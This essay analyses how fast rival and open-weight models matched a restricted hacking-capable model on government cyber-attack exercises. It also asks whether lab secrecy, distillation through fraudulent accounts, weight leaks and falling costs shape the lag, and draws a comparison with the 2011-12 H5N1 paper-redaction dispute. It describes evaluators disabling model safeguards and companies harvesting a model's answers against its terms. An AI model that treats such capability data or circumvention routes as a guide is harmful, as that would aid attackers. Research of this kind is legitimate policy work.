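| Doing Life Advanced, the same kind of attack from outside | completed 1 of 10 runs | completed none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy, with strong protection and no planted way in | completed none of 12 runs | completed none of 12 runs |

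AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. It ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and Kimi did not refuse anything.

With 10 to 12 attempts at each exercise, AISI could not rule out modest differences in either direction. Both models failed Zero Energy, but this is little evidence that they were equally capable, because a much weaker model would also have scored zero. AISI did not separately test exploit-building, where Mythos Preview's lead had been clearest and where Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability. The results therefore suggest that the two models were about equally good at carrying out attacks from start to finish, but do not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench or ExploitGym.

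Mythos 5 was somewhat better than Mythos Preview, so a model that equals Mythos 5 on these exercises has presumably passed Mythos Preview on them. By the time it did, the leading models had improved again. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the level of the best closed models of December 2026.

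Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for the desktop computer that the Lawfare commentator imagined. Moonshot says the model has about three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so it needs a rack of specialised hardware or rented machines. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need about 160 gigabytes at the same compression, which an expensive workstation could hold. Renting is inexpensive, though, as AISI spent about $42 on each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service.

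### Was the forecast right?

The lag since 7 April depends heavily on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Follower | How close | Days to announcement or test | Days to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 runs in 10, against 3 for the early Mythos Preview | at most 23 | not published |
| Completing The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 run in 10 | 100 | about 111 |
| "Key benchmarks" cited by Axios | GPT-5.5-Cyber | ahead of Mythos 5 | at most 77 | not published |
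| Anthropic's exploit test | GLM-5.3 | 50 successes, against 56 | 129 | about 143 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | No open-weight model by 16 October | GLM-5.3 still behind | more than 192 | more than 192 |
| AISI's new exercises | Kimi K3.1 Pro | level with Mythos 5 | 200 | 211 |

The forecast was six to 18 months, but OpenAI probably equaled Mythos Preview before the six-month mark in October (day 183). GPT-5.5 was only a partial match, because it came close to the early checkpoint but not to the version that Glasswing participants used. OpenAI kept improving its models through the summer, though, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

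For open-weight models, the forecast was about right, at the early end of its range. The broader evidence suggests that the first to catch up was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was available for download just under seven months after Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 caught up in less than five months, which would mean the forecast was wrong. Nothing in the record supports the later part of the range.

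Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Mythos Preview's level on AISI's exercises in the autumn of 2026, earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied. At the old pace, the best closed models would have reached that level in about November 2026. Open-weight models were then four to seven months behind closed ones, so they would have reached it between March and June 2027. This is a rough calculation, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests and the seven-month figure has a wide interval. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's large jump did not give it a correspondingly long lead. AISI likewise concluded that the gap of four to seven months had broadly held, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5.

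One reason may be that the jump did not depend on a secret only Anthropic knew. OpenAI made a similar jump the same month, and two Chinese companies followed after giving their models more practice. If the main ingredients were a strong general model and a lot of automatically checked training, any company with both could have followed once it decided to.

### What did the restriction delay?

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so restricting Mythos Preview did not delay people who wanted a model they could download. They would have had to wait for Z.ai or Moonshot to release one either way. The realistic alternative was to sell Mythos Preview as an online service from 7 April, as Anthropic does with most of its models.

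Ordinary customers waited 63 days for Fable 5 because of Anthropic's restriction. The dates suggest that Fable 5 was one of the two models the government later made Anthropic withdraw. If so, that order delayed steady access for most of these customers until 1 July, day 85.

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, a criminal with a login would have gained something, but how much depends on the safeguards. If Anthropic could already have protected it as well as Fable 5, the criminal would have got little hacking help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, restricting the model substituted for them and gave Anthropic two months to build them. In either case, GPT-5.5 was publicly available before the end of April, but it was an imperfect replacement for Mythos Preview because it had its own safeguards and was a few months less advanced on Epoch AI's index.

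The restriction itself therefore gave defenders at most about two months in which they had a model of this class and people with ordinary accounts did not. The rest of their head start, until people could download a comparable model, came from the time other companies needed to build one and from Anthropic's usual practice of keeping its weights private. Reports that describe the whole delay from April to the autumn as a result of Project Glasswing credit the programme with a delay that an ordinary closed release would also have produced.

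Rivals could also have lost the chance to train on Mythos Preview's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this kind of denial works. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that secretly trained its own model on Claude's answers would collect few about hacking. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard tests but badly at building exploits. AISI and CAISI saw the American models' full ability only because they tested them with the safeguards turned off.

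The explanation fits Kimi K3, but Moonshot may simply not have trained it much for hacking yet. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score through practice, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, built on the same base as Kimi K3, improved greatly on it within about three months. Neither company seems to have needed Anthropic's blocked answers for these gains, although general skills learned from American models may have helped. Besides, The Decoder's argument is about safeguards on models already on sale, which would have applied without Project Glasswing. The restriction added 63 days in which would-be distillers could get no answers from a model of this class. It plausibly delayed Chinese developers by zero to two months, with the low end more likely.

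The announcement may have encouraged rivals to build the same ability, because it showed them that a general model could become very good at hacking and that governments and large companies would take notice. Within about four months, Z.ai had decided to train for the same ability and advertised it. But selling Mythos Preview openly would have revealed at least as much, so any such encouragement came from announcing the model, and only partly from restricting it. Anthropic could have avoided it only by keeping quiet, and Fortune had already found the draft announcement in March.

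## Did followers fall further behind as laboratories published less?

Each case so far concerns one model, so chance or a single follower's priorities may have determined the delay. Looking at the whole field provides a broader test. Leading laboratories disclose much less about their models than they did in 2020. If secrecy slows the spread of capabilities, followers should have fallen further behind since then.

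On most measures, followers have not fallen further behind. The best open-weight models have stayed roughly two to six months behind the best closed ones since 2024, and the gap in hacking ability has narrowed. But these measures miss some of the effect of secrecy, and followers also gained money, chips and access to each other's research over the same years.

### What laboratories stopped publishing

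Unlike the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, computing power and methods, citing competition and safety as its reasons. Two months later Google kept the size of PaLM 2 secret, though it had published the size of the first PaLM. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had added internal reviews and a six-month embargo for generative AI papers it considered strategic.

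By 2026 the secrecy also limited what outside inspectors could publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

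Laboratories still disclose some data. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's own chart. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Rivals can learn from these figures how far Anthropic has got and how little computing it needed, but not its methods.

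### The measured lags

Most estimates take an open-weight model, find when a closed model first reached the same score, and count the time between. Epoch AI and AISI have each measured the lag for more than one period, so they offer the best evidence of a trend. The table adds figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and from the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

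| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024, against GPT-3.5 Turbo | general | about 16 months |
| SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024, against GPT-4o | general | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | the best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | general | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | the best available, January to May 2026 | general | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter rule |
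| AISI | models from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | models tested by July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | general; hacking | about 6 months; about 4 months |
| Mozilla | summer 2026 | length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026; Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | general | 64 days; 175 days |

The measured lag can depend more on the choice of tests than on the year. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024. On SemiAnalysis's tests, the same model had passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was over a year old, but scored below GPT-4o, with 86 points to its 95.5. SemiAnalysis used different tests for each period because older tests become saturated. This keeps each comparison informative but makes lags from different periods hard to compare.

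Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and uses it to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counts the days since that date and averages the counts over the whole period. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 in November 2025. If we ignore whether that difference is statistically significant, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

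Epoch AI's main estimate uses a more generous rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag in 2026 from four months to six. Under the generous rule, noisier tests also make the lag appear shorter. The rise from three months to four is too small to be good evidence that followers are falling further behind, especially since the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over five months. In 2024, Epoch AI used individual tests and estimated the lag at about a year.

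Raschka measures the lag on the day a model's weights become public, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An average over all days, like Epoch AI's, includes these waits between releases, so it should be longer than Raschka's figure on the same data.

Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Closed models could manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and their limit was doubling every 5.5 months:

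*lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months*

Mozilla estimated the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla promotes open software, and trends fitted to a short period often don't last.

### Hacking, and tests that developers have not seen

The gap has narrowed most clearly in hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The range of four to seven months for the gap comes from these two comparisons.

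DeepSeek's V4-Pro was further behind on the long attacks. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new. So the range describes only the best open-weight model. AISI has also published few details of its 2025 tests. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so they may look slightly further behind than they were.

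CAISI used a statistical method that estimates models' abilities and tests' difficulty together, so it could compare models that were given different tests. It rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking and with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall. But the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 varied widely between tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public set of programming problems, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, it scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Both scored close to the maximum in mathematics.

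The pattern extends beyond one model. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1. That finding is the best evidence that followers have since fallen somewhat further behind.

Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, which raises a model's scores more than its general ability. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 465* that he suspects Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the standard tests, and that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark works for a competitor, but CAISI's private test supports his view. The lag in general ability in 2026 was therefore probably longer than four months, perhaps six to nine.

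### Why a steady lag does not prove that secrecy failed

A lag based on public releases also ignores models that laboratories have not released. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is four months, but the true lag is six. If the laboratory instead holds its models for five months, and followers take three months longer to match them, the measured lag stays at four months while the true lag grows to nine. Epoch AI and Raschka both mention unreleased models as a limitation. This limitation matters especially here because the longer a laboratory holds back its models, the more the usual measure understates its lead.

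The larger difficulty is the lack of a comparison with a field in which laboratories published everything. In an invented example, the lag is 12 months in 2023 and would have been 10 with full publication. By 2026 followers have more chips and skill, so the lag is four months and would have been one with full publication. The lag has fallen by two thirds, but the delay caused by withholding has risen from two months to three. The measured lags do not rule out such a history.

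Followers' resources grew. Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. The company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. This growth did not help everyone equally, because leading laboratories bought many of the chips and export controls kept some from Chinese developers.

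Export controls should have lengthened the lag of Chinese developers. If it stayed about the same, something else must have been shortening it, such as better methods, smuggled chips or distillation. But access to chips can't fully explain the lag. Amazon has far better access than Moonshot, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind on release and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64. Hardware can matter less than when a company starts, how much it cares about the result and how good its researchers are.

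Followers also published what the leaders had stopped publishing, as DeepSeek did with R1's training method. This openness may have cancelled much of the effect of the leaders' secrecy, but followers could stop sharing such work. Alibaba offered its Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, and Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open-weight releases it examined came with a full recipe for its training data. If followers became as secretive as the leaders, the lag might grow, and the leaders' secrets would matter more.

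Comparing the leading closed laboratories removes some of these complications, because they all have large budgets and many chips. In Epoch AI's data for April and May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 156, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. Open-weight models were eight points, or four months, behind the leader on average, so the three-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is worth about six weeks. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in each score. Secrecy did not give any of these companies a long general lead. However, each may have had secrets of similar value, which would leave them level even if those secrets were slowing the others down.

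### How capabilities get past secrecy

The hardest thing to hide from rivals is that something works, because a company has to show what its model can do in order to sell it. Even broad statistics can help a follower decide where to spend money. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A rival can infer from this that most of the improvement came from training after pretraining, but not how to do that training.

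Distillation gets closer to the method itself. When Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of it in February 2026, it also described what each had asked Claude through fraudulent accounts:

- MiniMax held more than 13 million exchanges, mainly about programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
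- Moonshot held more than 3.4 million, on programming, data analysis and operating a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek held more than 150,000. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic did not publish the records. But the claims are specific, and other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. The companies linked to the accounts probably did collect the answers.

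It is harder to say how much the answers helped. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of training R1, so 150,000 good answers could make a real difference at that stage, but they would be negligible beside the trillions of words used in pretraining. Distillation can therefore add particular skills once a follower has built a strong base model, but it can't replace that model.

The dispute became political in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, he also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips subject to export controls. Shen (2026) collected the replies in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Several researchers objected that the officials had offered no evidence. Others argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's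 answers, which may be a good legal defence but doesn't address whether the answers helped Moonshot make K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had only 15 days to train a leading model on Fable 5's answers. This is a strong argument against the idea that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from those answers. It is weaker against the charge that Moonshot added some of them in the last stage of training, because two weeks might be enough for that. Xian also left out the few days in June when Anthropic had first offered Fable 5, and his argument does not address the February accusations, which concerned older Claude models.

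Leaks of model weights are rarer but spread capabilities faster. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, so the leak arguably ended the public's long wait for an equivalent of GPT-3. Researchers at Stanford University then spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA into a usable chatbot by training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They had Meta's permission to use the weights, but the leak let anyone else repeat the work.

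The LLaMA leak probably gave the public a model of that quality about three months early. Falcon-40B, which was roughly as good as the largest LLaMA, could be downloaded by late May, and Meta released Llama 2 in July with a licence that allowed most commercial use. One or two leaks in several years can't explain why open-weight models kept up with so many later closed ones.

Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Kaplan and McCandlish worked on OpenAI's 2020 research on scaling before they helped found Anthropic, which had trained its first Claude by spring 2022. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by April 2026 its Muse Spark was within a few points of the leading models on Epoch AI's index. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new staff explain only part of its progress.

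Some followers work out a withheld method themselves. On the day that DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot published an account of its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Both companies had trained their models by rewarding correct answers, and they had arrived at broadly similar methods within about four months of OpenAI's announcement of o1. They were not fully independent, because they had read the same public research and both knew from o1 that reasoning was worth pursuing. But keeping the method secret gave OpenAI little protection against two competent teams that were already looking for it.

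### How fast the price falls

Even a follower that learns no secrets benefits from falling costs. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result about sixfold each year. If a result costs $100 million today, then after *t* years:

*cost = $100 million ÷ 6^t*

| Time since the first result | Cost of matching it |
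|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 6 months | $41 million |
| 12 months | $17 million |
| 18 months | $7 million |
| 24 months | $3 million |

A company that can spend $50 million has to wait less than five months, and one that can spend $10 million about 15 months. Cheaper chips would shorten both waits. Withholding the weights does nothing to stop this process, so it protects against a poorer group only for a limited time, even if the secret never leaks.

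The calculation assumes that followers learn of better algorithms as they appear, which secrecy could prevent. Suppose that followers get only a fourfold gain each year because the leaders keep the rest secret. The company with $10 million then has to wait 20 months instead of 15. Hiding a single result would delay it less than hiding a steady stream of improvements.

The sixfold figure may also be too high for this purpose. Newer models tend to be better prepared for the tests used to measure progress, so they can match an old score with less computing power than they would need to match the old ability. Kimi K2.5 illustrates the uncertainty. It came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated computing power. A sixfold yearly gain would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only 2.3 in that time. Distillation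 or preparation for the tests might explain the rest, or the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, might be much too high.

Some improvements mainly help those who already have a lot of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that found a similar pattern in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations to 28-fold at 10¹⁷. A group with $10 million may therefore see costs fall more slowly than the table suggests.

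### Could a well-guarded method keep a lead?

Secrecy is also most likely to work when a technique is useful only at large scale. If the technique looks useless in small experiments, a follower that can afford only those has no reason to pursue it, and the leader's secret may last for years. AlphaFold 3 kept a long lead on antibodies despite many capable rivals, although secrecy may explain only part of it.

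Leading laboratories have other advantages that followers can't easily copy. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A follower could know the method and still lack the hundreds of millions of users, so withholding the method would add little to the lead.

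Algorithms may matter more than anything else a laboratory keeps private. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish added that progress could speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic can't see its competitors' records, so this is a guess. If it is right, the company has methods that others lack, and a laboratory whose AI systems kept producing new methods could extend its lead by publishing nothing.

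But algorithmic progress is easier to copy than progress from chips, because a company that learns of a better method can use it on the hardware it already has. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, followers need less than five months to close a twofold gap and a little over seven to close a threefold one.

A steady lag of four months corresponds to an advantage of about 1.8 times. A laboratory could keep that advantage for years by finding new secrets as fast as followers worked out the old ones, in which case secrecy would cause most of the lag. But secrecy would cause almost none of it if followers simply needed four months to train and test a model whose methods they already knew. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare when each laboratory first used a method with when it could have used it, and only the laboratories have those records.

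## What happened when a US board asked for the H5N1 bird flu papers to be censored?

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board asked them to publish their conclusions but leave out the methods, then reversed its recommendation 101 days later. This dispute was similar to the one over AI research, but it took place largely in public, so its dates, votes and arguments are known. AI laboratories keep private the records that could show what their secrecy achieved.

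H5N1 mostly infects birds and rarely infects people, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it by early 2012 had died. It did not pass easily from person to person, and before these experiments scientists were unsure whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. Flu researchers use ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects. A virus that spreads between ferrets may also spread between people, although ferrets are an imperfect guide.

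Ron Fouchier, who led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted his paper to Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, submitted his to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. In autumn 2011 the government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* traces the board's origins to 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. Scientists feared the government would respond by censoring research, so they offered to regulate themselves with the help of an advisory board, which the government created in 2004. The board could not block a paper's publication, and could review a paper only when officials asked it to.

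The table counts days from the board's public request:

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| about −100 | September 2011 | Fouchier describes his result at a conference in Malta |
| about −60 | October 2011 | The board reviews both papers |
| 0 | 20 December 2011 | The government announces the board's request to remove the methods |
| 31 | 20 January 2012 | 39 flu researchers announce a 60-day pause in such experiments |
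| 58–59 | 16–17 February | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favours full publication |
| 101 | 30 March | The board recommends publishing both papers |
| 122 | 20 April | The US government agrees |
| 134 | 2 May | Nature publishes Kawaoka's paper in full |
| 185 | 22 June | Science publishes Fouchier's paper in full |
| about 400 | January 2013 | The researchers end their pause |

### How long was the delay?

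Kawaoka's paper came out 134 days after the board's request of 20 December, and Fouchier's came out 185 days after it. Withholding may have caused only part of that delay, because the journals might not have been ready to publish on the date of the request. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the plan was to publish the shortened versions in March 2012. If the full versions would otherwise have appeared in mid-March, the dispute delayed Kawaoka's paper by 48 days and Fouchier's by 99. If the journals would otherwise have published in December, the delays were the full 134 and 185 days, or slightly more.

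Fouchier's paper took longer partly because the board wanted further scientific clarifications. The Dutch government was also conducting its own review.

These figures apply to people who had to wait for the journals. There was no delay for researchers who had already seen the papers. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* cites Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, as saying that many flu researchers had seen them by February.

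### Why the board wanted the methods removed

Board members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January 2012. Their article is reprinted with the official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They could not say how likely an attack was, because that depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people. But they thought the worst case was a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918, and that the world was poorly prepared for it.

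The board proposed publishing the conclusion that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but sharing the methods only with approved researchers and health officials. Knowing the conclusion would greatly help health officials prepare for the virus to adapt in nature. The board thought that publishing it alone would preserve most of the benefit, while the methods would mainly help someone trying to make a similar virus. All the members who voted in December supported the proposal.

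The board also worried that publication would encourage more laboratories to work on such viruses, making an accidental release more likely. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as secondary to the concern about deliberate misuse, at least at first. Removing the methods would have done little to reduce this risk, because a laboratory with the skill to do such work safely could probably have managed without them.

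The most serious objection to censoring the papers was that the details someone could use to make a dangerous virus were also useful for detecting one. The experts at the WHO meeting argued that people who monitor flu in birds could look for the genetic changes the two teams had found, and perhaps spot a dangerous strain early, but only if they had the details. The details might also help in developing vaccines.

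Six members of the board later replied that this benefit was mostly theoretical, because viruses in nature might change in other ways and looking for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. They also doubted that existing monitoring could detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* mentions an analysis by Nature that likewise suggested monitoring programmes needed other kinds of support before they could use such data. The health benefits of publishing in spring 2012 instead of a year or two later were therefore probably small, though a vaccine developer might have gained more.

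### Why redaction failed

Nature and Science agreed in principle to publish the papers with parts removed, but only if the US government set up a system for giving the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. The government said on 20 December that it was working on one, but none existed by March.

The government could have started earlier. About five years before, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario and concluded that the government would need this kind of system. He told Nature that they had informed the board, without result. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, said that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job".

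Participants at the WHO meeting noted that such a system would need somebody to decide who qualified, run it, send the details securely to laboratories around the world, and keep hundreds of readers from passing them on. They thought nobody could arrange this quickly, and they doubted that the details would stay confidential. They agreed that redaction was not workable for these two papers, though such a system might be useful for later ones.

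Much of the information was also already public. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts how Fouchier told a flu conference that his result was "very bad news", and how the press took up the story. Participants at the WHO meeting thought knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the details that had not come out, because neither team had used new methods. Ebright expected those details to leak online. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

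Export controls made the problem worse. They can apply to technical information as well as goods, but US rules largely exempt research that scientists publish openly. Restricting a paper could therefore bring it under those controls just when officials wanted to send it to foreign health laboratories. In a footnote to its March 2012 policy, the government acknowledged that restricting publication might have such consequences, and the WHO group cited the complexity of national and international law as an obstacle.

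Censorship also posed a diplomatic problem, because researchers elsewhere depend on virus samples from countries where H5N1 circulates. In 2011, after years of hard negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that countries would share samples and recipients would share the benefits. Both teams had obtained their samples through WHO's network. If the United States had decided who could read the results, the countries that supplied the virus might have stopped cooperating. The board gave this risk as one of its reasons for changing its mind.

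Finally, two teams had independently reached similar results, using different methods and finding different sets of genetic changes, so censoring one paper would have left the other uncensored. During its review, the board also learned of further work on the subject that was close to publication. The board had no legal power, and it would have had to repeat the process for each new paper, with teams in several countries.

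### The reversal

On 30 March the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It also voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, reports several reasons for the change. The board had received confidential new evidence about the benefits and risks. Both teams had also revised their papers. They had added no new data, but Fouchier now made it clearer that his airborne virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it. He said the board had misunderstood how lethal the virus was. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against the papers if they had come back unchanged.

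For months, much of the press had also believed that the altered virus was as deadly as the natural one. Fouchier said he had not felt free to correct this while the papers were under review. So withholding the details also prolonged the mistake, and may have made the experiments look more dangerous than they were.

After the revisions, the 12 members in the majority thought that neither paper gave enough information to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and they asked Fouchier not to add any that would. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's revised paper would allow misuse in the near term, because his altered virus still appeared to be as dangerous as the original. They were less worried by Kawaoka's paper, since he had worked with less virulent strains. The disagreement was therefore mostly about biology and much less about the value of openness.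 More experiments might have settled it, but many people wanted to stop those experiments.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who still had concerns about Fouchier's paper, thought the meeting had been unfair. In a letter of 12 April leaked to Nature, he wrote that its agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said that most of the experts did this kind of research and had an interest in the result. Officials had not invited the disinterested scientists he recommended, and nobody from the front line of flu monitoring was there. He called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had attended.

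The board's official report gives a different impression, listing public health officials, journal editors and security experts among those consulted. Without a full list of speakers, it is hard to say who was right. Osterholm described himself as a supporter of such research, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss. The WHO meeting certainly had the problem he complained of, since most of its 22 participants were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka.

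Osterholm's letter also raised the question of what options the board had. According to Maher, officials had in effect ruled out redaction before the March meeting, so members had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Members who still preferred the December compromise could not vote for it. The 12 votes therefore show that most members thought publishing Fouchier's paper was better than suppressing it, but not necessarily that they thought it was safe to publish. Some had clearly changed their minds about the danger, while others may only have lost their preferred option. The whole board still urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive results.

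### Did the delay slow anyone down?

Both journals eventually published everything, so nobody can observe how long redaction would have delayed people. Judging from the record, it might not have delayed an established flu laboratory, which could have worked out the missing steps while arranging a high-security building, virus samples and animal experiments.

The methods would have mattered most to people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", such as a capable microbiologist who had never worked on flu, or a government starting a weapons programme. Nobody knows how many such people there were or whether any had harmful plans. The dispute kept the papers from them for about six months at most, and gave the subject far more publicity than two papers in scientific journals would normally get. As with GPT-2, anyone following the news learned that the result was achievable.

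Other teams were already working on this line of research, so publication did not start it. In May 2013, a year after Kawaoka's paper came out, Chen Hualan's team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China published a related result in Science. The team had taken a different approach, so the date is weak evidence about whether the missing methods had mattered.

The larger problem in interpreting the record is that the researchers stopped work at the same time. They paused experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and any further experiments with the viruses they had already made. They planned to stop for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), they extended the pause by almost eight months, after which three leading researchers called for the work to resume. The group formally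 ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began.

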